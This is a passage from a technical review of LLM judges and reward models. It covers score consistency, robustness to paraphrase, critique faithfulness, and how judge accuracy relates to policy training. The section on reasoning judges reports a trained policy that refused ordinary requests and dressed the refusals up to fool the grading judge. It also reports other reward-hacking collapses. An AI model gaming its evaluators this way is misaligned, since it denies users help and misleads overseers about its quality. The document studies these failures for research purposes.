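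The scores a model gives to responses one at a time can also contradict its own comparisons. It might give one goldfish poem a 7 and another a 6, then rank the second higher when comparing them side by side. *FairJudge* measures how often the two ways of judging agree.

| Model | Agreement between single scores and comparisons |
|---|---|
| FlexVL-7B, trained judge | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 52.9% |
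| Qwen2.5-72B | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.6% |
| FairJudge-8B | 65.5% |

Larger models weren't more consistent. Some of the disagreement probably comes from ties, because a model may give two responses the same score but still pick one when comparing them.

FairJudge trains Qwen3-VL-8B in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to apply a rubric. Direct preference optimization, which makes a preferred output more likely relative to a rejected one, then trains it to ignore changes in order, length and formatting. Finally, GRPO rewards it when its scores for single responses agree with its comparisons between responses.

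This raised consistency by 4.9 points, which still leaves about a third of cases in conflict. Accuracy, measured as agreement with the reference labels on FairJudge's own benchmark, rose from 66.4% to 71.5%, but only to 68.9% without the last stage. The benchmark comes from the same process as the training data, so the gain may be smaller on other data. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by always preferring the longer poem.

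### Changes of wording

A good scorer should give nearly the same score when a prompt or response changes in wording but not in meaning. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models on pairs from RM-Bench altered in ten ways. Five changed the prompt, such as adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link at the end, and five changed the responses, such as using synonyms, translating them or adding Markdown.

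They measured each model's confidence in the better response, using the Bradley–Terry formula, before and after the change. If $\Delta M$ is the drop in confidence for a pair, the effect size is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta M)}{\text{std}(\Delta M)}$$

Suppose confidence drops by 0.1, 0 and 0.2 on three pairs. The mean drop and the standard deviation are both 0.1, so the effect size is 1. To check whether a drop could be due to chance, the researchers randomly reversed the signs of the individual drops many times and counted how often this produced an equally strong result.

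On chat questions, translation significantly reduced the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, and synonyms did so for 20. An irrelevant web link affected 13. All three changes affected Skywork-Reward-V2, which had resisted most of Zhou and colleagues' tests. The effect sizes were 0.55 for translation, 0.45 for synonyms and 0.26 for the link. Models were much steadier on math and code than on chat and safety.

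Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 models failed on changes to both prompts and responses, but their detailed results for chat show 15 failing on both and 22 failing on at least one. The effect size also doesn't show how many verdicts changed, since a model can become less confident and still prefer the better response. Synonyms don't always preserve quality, either. Replacing "bowl" with "basin" could spoil the rhythm of a poem about a goldfish, which would justify a lower score.

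Only three of the 26 models were generative, and all three were general-purpose models without judge training. Their effect sizes for translation were between 0.14 and 0.24, smaller than those of most scalar models, but these results are weak evidence about generative reward models that write a critique first. Zang and colleagues also found that, among ten of the scalar and other reward models they audited, those with larger drops led to weaker policies when the training data contained similar changes.

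They did not test a remedy. Ordinary voting wouldn't help much, because every judgement is based on the same wording of the prompt. Averaging scores over several paraphrases of the prompt might help, but each paraphrase needs its own judgement.

### The right score for the wrong reason

A score can be right even though the critique above it is wrong. IRPM's critiques closely match its scores. When GPT-5 guessed the scores from the critiques alone, its guesses had a correlation of about 0.9 with the real scores. Song and colleagues also had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 answer yes-or-no questions about 1,000 critiques. On average, the two models judged that 90.3% covered the main points, 95.9% were factually correct, and 86.0% gave reasons relevant to the score.

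The correlation doesn't show that the critiques are accurate. Suppose a poem about a goldfish rhymes perfectly, but the model writes that the rhymes fail and gives it a 4. GPT-5 can predict the 4 from the critique, even though both the critique and the score are wrong. Because the model writes the score after the critique, we should expect GPT-5's predictions to match the scores closely whether or not the critiques are accurate.

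The correlation also doesn't show that the critique caused the score. A model might choose a 4 as soon as it reads the poem and then write complaints to match, and GPT-5 would guess those scores just as well. A better test would change the critique and see whether the score changed.

The yes-or-no check tests for correctness, but language models may be poor at judging it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested three models on 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled themselves.

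| Model | Asked whether the critique is correct | Comparing its main points with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

An accuracy of 27% on a yes-or-no question suggests that GPT-4o mini approved nearly everything and that many of the critiques were flawed. The sample is small, and it doesn't include the two models that checked IRPM, which may be better at judging critiques. Still, Song and colleagues' figure of 95.9% would be more convincing if people had checked some of the critiques.

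Comparison with human critiques, the more reliable method, showed that judges often reached correct verdicts through flawed reasoning. The critique was flawed in 26% of correct verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. In one example, a judge compared two accounts of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and picked the right one for its structure, while the human critic rejected the other for historical errors.

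Faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right number in math, but a judge comparing two responses can easily reach the right verdict without sound reasoning because there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose a judge finds the real difference in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It gets 80% right, and a quarter of those correct verdicts are lucky guesses.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many of a human annotator's reasons a judge also gives. They split each annotator's explanation into separate points, had the judge list five reasons, and used another model to match the two lists one to one. In one example, a user wants ads of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both choose the right response. o3 points out that the other response is too long and never names the product, and its list matches three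 of the four human reasons. o3-mini's list matches none of them. It credits the winning response for its emoji and for its "under 100 characters" label, without counting the characters.

Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini found almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. The best models found only about 40%. A model can have a low share even when its own reasons are right, because a valid point that the annotator left out earns no credit.

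When Wang and colleagues trained a judge on verdicts alone, its reasons got worse, because the reward didn't depend on the work of checking evidence. The judge gave 21% of the reasons that humans gave, down from 25%, and the share of its own reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

Their remedy multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the human reasons, so the judge needs both to score well. This raised the share of human reasons the judge found to 37%. Compared with training on verdicts alone, it also raised the 30-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench and from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench. On creative writing, which wasn't the source of the training reasons, the judge found 25% of the reasons, compared with 24% before training and 17% after training on verdicts alone. Rewarding only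 the reasons failed because the judge's verdicts then contradicted its critiques.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses a similar reward but adds a bonus when the verdict is correct and the critique matches a human's. Human critiques are scarce, so a second model learns to predict the match for examples without one. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, average accuracy over seven tests rose from 61.6% to 63.4%, and each training step took 26% longer.

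Both remedies are for pairwise judges, but pointwise judges have the same weakness. IRPM's mean rule rewards a judgement for its score, regardless of its critique. Jin and colleagues' essay scorer, which judged one essay at a time, also wrote worse feedback after training on scores alone. A comparable remedy for IRPM would need human critiques of individual responses. HelpSteer3's critiques would be only partly suitable, because they explain why one response is better than another.

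## Does a more accurate scorer train a better model?

A much more accurate scorer usually trains a better model, but a slightly more accurate one may not, and in several experiments the less accurate scorer trained the better model. Benchmarks test a scorer on responses collected in advance, but during reinforcement learning the policy keeps generating new ones, and the scorer's rewards determine which kinds become more common.

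### Why accuracy on fixed pairs may not carry over

Suppose a scorer's only flaw is that it gives 10 to any poem that ends with a moral, and 1 in 1,000 of the policy's poems do. A benchmark of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 poems, of which about two end with a moral, so the flaw changes the scorer's accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

In training, the policy might write eight poems for each of 1,000 prompts, and about eight of those groups would include a poem with a moral. If that poem gets 10 and the other seven get 6, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. Morals then become more common until nearly every poem ends with one. By then all the poems get 10, so every advantage is zero, even though the scorer's benchmark accuracy hasn't changed.

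This flaw affects best-of-N selection less because selection doesn't change the policy. With 16 poems per prompt, only about 1.6% of prompts would produce a poem with a moral.

Raychev and colleagues point out that scorers with the same error rate can also harm the policy by different amounts, depending on which pairs they get wrong. If a scorer misjudges a random 10% of pairs, many of its errors cancel out, but if it misjudges the 10% in which one poem ends with a moral, the errors all push the policy in the same direction. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation for their results but did not measure it.

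### How well benchmarks predict training results

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 with their performance in practice. They report a strong correlation for best-of-N selection, but for training with PPO they claim only that the benchmark provides a "helpful signal". One reason is that the best reward model depends on the policy being trained. When the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, the trained policy could be significantly worse, so the reward model at the top of the leaderboard may be the wrong choice.

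Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, give exact correlations for a narrower task, predicting what an individual user wants. Both answers in each of the benchmark's 2,830 pairs are good, but only the chosen one covers the points that matter to that user. They used each of six scalar reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO training of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. A larger Qwen model graded the results against each user's criteria. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between the order of the six models on a benchmark and their order in use.

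| Benchmark | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM, personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

These results don't support Ma and colleagues' claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. With only six models, a random ordering would reach a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Testing each model on about 1,000 pairs per subject area, which they cite as the reason the rankings are reliable, makes each model's accuracy more certain, but six models are too few to establish a correlation. Also, none of the six was a generative reward model.

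### Reasoning judges and misleading policies

Two 2026 experiments trained policies with generative judges, some of which reasoned before judging and some of which didn't. They reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In March, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies with their pointwise judges, which had learned to imitate the 0-to-9 scores of a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, with eight responses per prompt. Both the training judge and the gold judge then scored each policy's responses to about 1,000 held-out prompts.

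Training with judges that didn't reason led to ordinary reward hacking. Most policies eventually scored close to 9 with the judge used to train them, while their gold scores rose for a time and then fell steeply. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the original policy didn't help at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

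The gold scores of policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policies' gold scores eventually declined.

The sudden rise came from a strategy that fooled the gold judge. The researchers read 100 responses from one of these Llama policies and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests and surrounded the refusal with text that made it look correct to a judge. The gold judge gave these responses high scores, although its prompt already included an instruction to treat attempts to manipulate the score as very poor quality. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

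The responses also misled a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, GPT-4.1 compares each model's responses with those of a baseline model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, after a correction for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
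| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model appears to match o3, which is a good reason to read its responses. The Qwen policies scored lower on this benchmark, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show whether other developers' models would be misled as easily.

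The reasoning judges therefore didn't prevent reward hacking. They imitated the gold judge closely enough for the policies to find a weakness that both shared. The judges that didn't reason had weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, so the gold judge's scores could reveal when a policy exploited them. The experiment doesn't show which policies a person would find more useful.

### Similar agreement, different policies

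Liu, Yu and colleagues also varied how they made the judges. These results are the clearest evidence in their paper that a judge's accuracy on fixed examples is a poor guide to how well it trains a model. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha between each trained judge and the gold judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
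| 14B, score only, with the gold judge's rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled from medium-effort reasoning | 0.860 | Better, but mostly below the high-effort judges |
| 4B, distilled from high-effort reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled from high-effort reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |

Three of these judges have almost the same agreement, about 0.86, but the policies trained with them turned out very differently. The judge with the highest agreement of all, which used rubrics without reasoning, still led to reward hacking.

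The successful judges were all distilled from the gold judge's long reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that access to this reasoning is essential. It probably taught the judges how the gold judge scores unusual responses, which the held-out test could hardly measure because it was made up of ordinary ones. That is useful if the gold judge scores unusual responses correctly, but in this experiment it was wrong about the ones that mattered.

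### Direct answers and better policies

In October, Raychev and colleagues got the opposite ranking on creative writing. Their gold judge, the Qwen3-32B model trained on Reddit votes, chose between two stories without reasoning. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its verdicts. They used supervised fine-tuning to train some judges to answer A or B directly, and GRPO to train others to reason first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct judges did.

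The policies, also Qwen3 models, learned by online direct preference optimization (online DPO). At each step the policy writes two stories for a prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancel out, the program discards the pair. Otherwise training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

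Here $y^+$ is the story the judge preferred, $y^-$ is the other one, $\pi$ is the policy's probability for a story, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss falls as the preferred story becomes more likely and the other less likely, relative to the original model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the original model.

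The gold judge compared stories from different points in training, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The table shows how much higher the policy's peak rating was when it was trained with a judge that answered directly than with a reasoning judge of the same size.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with direct answers | 95% interval |
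|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The judges that answered directly won in seven of the eight settings, and their average lead across all eight was 126 points. Five of the intervals exclude zero. However, the intervals reflect only the randomness in which comparisons the gold judge made. Each setting had only one training run, and a second might have come out differently.

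Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling by an average of 130 points from their peak to the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Training the judge had raised the policy's peak, but the policy finished slightly behind one trained with the same model before any judge training, which had a gold rating of 542.

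### Which judge checkpoint, and how large a judge

Raychev and colleagues also tested versions of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge saved at several points in its training. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step version. This suggests that a developer should save several versions of a judge and try each in a short policy run, instead of automatically keeping the most accurate. The result is one comparison on a reduced set of prompts, so it doesn't show that judges generally become less useful for training policies late in their own training.

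The size of the judge mattered more consistently. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average of the five best gold ratings was as follows.

| Judge size | Direct answers | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |

A 4-billion-parameter judge that answered directly reached 1,467, so making the judge larger than the policy still helped. Reasoning judges also improved with size, but the 14-billion-parameter one did slightly worse than the 8-billion one. A line fitted across all the settings gives a gain of about 136 points for each doubling of a direct judge's size and 116 for a reasoning judge's. The line has six coefficients and was fitted to only 16 data points, so it is a weak basis for predicting other runs.

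Larger policies reached higher peak ratings, but with a reasoning judge they also peaked sooner. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. A stronger policy may find the judge's errors faster, although the ratings alone can't establish that.

### Why the experiments disagree

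The experiments differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Liu, Yu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training of reasoning judges | Distillation from the gold judge, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Training of direct judges | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Scoring form | Mainly pointwise, 0 to 9 | Pairwise |
| Policy algorithm | GRPO, eight responses per prompt | Online DPO, two responses per prompt |
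| Length of policy training | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning | Qwen3-32B, without reasoning |
| Tasks | General instructions | Creative writing |

How the judges were trained explains a good part of the conflict. Raychev and colleagues could not train their reasoning judges on the gold judge's reasoning, because that judge gave only a verdict. When Liu, Yu and colleagues left out distillation, their reasoning judges led to reward hacking too. So both experiments found problems with reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone. This doesn't explain why the direct judges in the October experiment were better than the reasoning ones, since both kinds failed in the March experiment.

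The gold judges may explain the rest. In each experiment, the judges that did better matched the gold judge in whether they reasoned or answered directly. Judges of the same form may favor the same responses and miss the same flaws, which would raise the gold scores of the policies they train. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility about their own result. Grading both sets of policies with both gold judges, and with people, could test it.

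The scoring form is a less likely cause. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy with pairwise judges. Again, the policy did well by the gold judge's standard only when the training judge reasoned. They tried this with only one policy because comparing all the responses in each group made training about six times slower.

Training length could matter, since the March policies didn't learn their most effective strategy until after step 700. The October runs ended well before that, although steps in the two experiments aren't equivalent. Nobody has tested whether the choice between GRPO and online DPO matters. Online DPO uses only the order of two responses and discards pairs on which the judge gives conflicting verdicts, so it should be less sensitive to a badly scaled score. Holding the policy closer to its starting point didn't help in either experiment. In October, the loosest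 setting tried, a $\beta$ of 0.002, gave the highest gold ratings.

Raychev and colleagues checked their result with a different judge, Qwen3-235B, which compared stories from the best versions of the policies on 40 prompts in each of two settings. It chose the stories from policies trained with direct judges in 17 of 40 cases when the judges had 4 billion parameters, and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The total is 42 of 80, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 41.7% to 63.1%, so the check doesn't show which policies were better.

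It does suggest that much of the lead depends on the gold judge. The Elo gaps in these two settings, 135 and 269 points, correspond to about 60 wins in the 80 comparisons. Some shortfall is natural because the researchers had picked the versions that the gold judge rated highest, but 42 wins is far fewer than 60.

High gold ratings also coincided with repetitive writing. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories that the policy trained with the direct judge wrote at its peak began with the same line. The gold judge receives only two stories at a time, so it can't penalise a policy for reusing an opening across all its stories, though a person who read a few dozen would notice the repetition at once.

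### Rewards built from rankings

A developer can also change how the judge's verdicts become rewards. Wang and colleagues argue in *RRC* that generative reward models are better at comparing responses than at scoring them. They also argue that label probabilities make poor rewards because they collapse after the judge writes a critique. They therefore use only the judge's choices and count how often each response wins.

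They tried two ways of counting. In self-competitive ranking, the judge compares the responses in a group with each other, and each response's reward is the number of comparisons it wins, multiplied by a constant. If four goldfish poems win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The size of the constant doesn't affect these advantages, because GRPO divides it out.

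The judge's verdicts sometimes form a cycle. Suppose it votes eight times on each pair and prefers poem A to B by 7 to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. The method accepts the clearest verdicts first and drops any that would complete a cycle, so it drops the vote for C over A and ranks the poems A, B, C.

In anchor-guided ranking, the judge compares each response with a fixed set of reference responses, or anchors, and the reward is the number of anchors the response beats. The anchors come from a model that doesn't change during training, so the standard stays the same while the policy improves.

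In self-competitive ranking, counting wins probably doesn't capture how much better one response is than another, although Wang and colleagues say it does. If the judge ranks consistently, four nearly identical poems get rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, just as four very different ones do, so the policy learns as strongly from a trivial difference as from a large one. Anchors can do better, because two similar poems will often beat the same number of anchors.

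The table shows results for a Llama-3.1-8B policy that reasons before it answers, trained with 8-billion-parameter reward models. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench are chat benchmarks graded by language models. MATH-500 tests math and MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge, and both have known answers.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4% | 46.6 | 38.8% | 55.4% |
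| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 49.8 | 42.0% | 52.7% |
| Label probability | 35.8% | 48.3 | 41.2% | 51.4% |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 56.6 | 46.4% | 55.1% |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 58.1 | 47.8% | 55.4% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3% | 59.8 | 48.6% | 56.9% |

The rise on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 41.3% comes partly from having the judge vote eight times on each comparison. Without voting, the result was 39.4%, so ranking accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. Wang and colleagues didn't average the label probability over eight critiques, though doing so might have improved that reward too.

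The results on MATH-500 and MMLU-Redux matter most here, because a policy can't raise its scores on them by writing text that appeals to a judge. On MATH-500, training with anchors led to a score 6.6 points higher than training with label probabilities. On MMLU-Redux, training with label probabilities lowered the policy's score by 4 points, and training with anchors without voting left it unchanged.

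Anchors make the number of judgements predictable, but it can still be high. With eight responses, eight anchors and eight votes, each prompt would need 512. Wang and colleagues found that 8 to 16 anchors already gave most of the benefit, and that results levelled off or fell slightly with 256.

### Pointwise scores as training rewards

Two pointwise scorers trained from comparisons have also produced better policies than larger or more accurate rivals.

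Song and colleagues used IRPM-32B to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions from WebInstruct, without the reference answers. They tested the trained model on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, higher than with the pairwise judge RRM-32B or the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. With four IRPM votes per response, accuracy reached 56.6%, which was also higher than with the pairwise judge RM-R1-32B, using a similar amount of compute.

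Ranking the reward models by benchmark accuracy would give a different order. RRM-32B has higher published accuracy than IRPM-32B on all four tests for which Song and colleagues list both.

| Benchmark | RRM-32B | IRPM-32B, one score |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 85.4% | 79.6% |
| JudgeBench | 76.0% | 74.6% |
| RewardBench | 91.2% | 87.3% |
| PPE, correctness | 75.3% | 70.0% |

The reversal may be due to how the program turned RRM's verdicts into rewards. To save time, it compared each of the eight responses in a group with only four others, so a response's reward depended partly on which four they were. This still took 32 judgements per prompt, while IRPM needed eight. A judge that is better at comparing two responses can lose that advantage when a program computes each score from only a few comparisons.

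A larger policy, Qwen2.5-14B, trained with a learned scorer, improved from 53.3% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3% to 44.9% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Training with WebInstruct's reference answers gave similar scores, 66.6% and 43.4%, but used four times as much data. Both tests have definite answers, so persuasive writing can't explain the gains.

Hu and colleagues tested CE-RM, their 4-billion-parameter scorer, on open-ended requests. They trained Qwen3-8B for 250 steps of GRPO on prompts from a set of 50,000, with eight responses per prompt. They compared CE-RM with CompassJudger1-32B, an older pointwise judge, and with a version of CE-RM that wrote separate criteria for each response. All the scores are from Arena-Hard.

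| Reward model | First version | Version 2, hard prompts | Version 2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 9.8% | 14.4% |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 74.7% | 13.6% | 39.4% |
| CE-RM with separate criteria | 72.1% | 13.5% | 39.9% |
| CE-RM | 77.6% | 18.2% | 49.1% |

Here the more accurate scorer, CE-RM, did train a better policy than CompassJudger. CE-RM averaged 77.4% on five reward-model benchmarks and CompassJudger 56.5%, a far larger gap than the one between RRM and IRPM. Shared criteria seem to have helped too, since the version with separate criteria trained a weaker policy on all three tests.

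With four responses per prompt, scoring each response four times and averaging the scores also raised the creative-writing result from 42.9% to 48.0%, almost as much as doubling the number of responses did.

The improvement in creative writing is the hardest to interpret. It is by far the largest of the three, and it comes from the same test on which Liu, Yu and colleagues' misleading policy won about 90% of comparisons. Hu and colleagues trained for far fewer steps than the 700 or more that policy needed, and their results show no sign of a similar strategy. But an LLM judge graded all three tests, and Hu and colleagues don't report having people read the responses.
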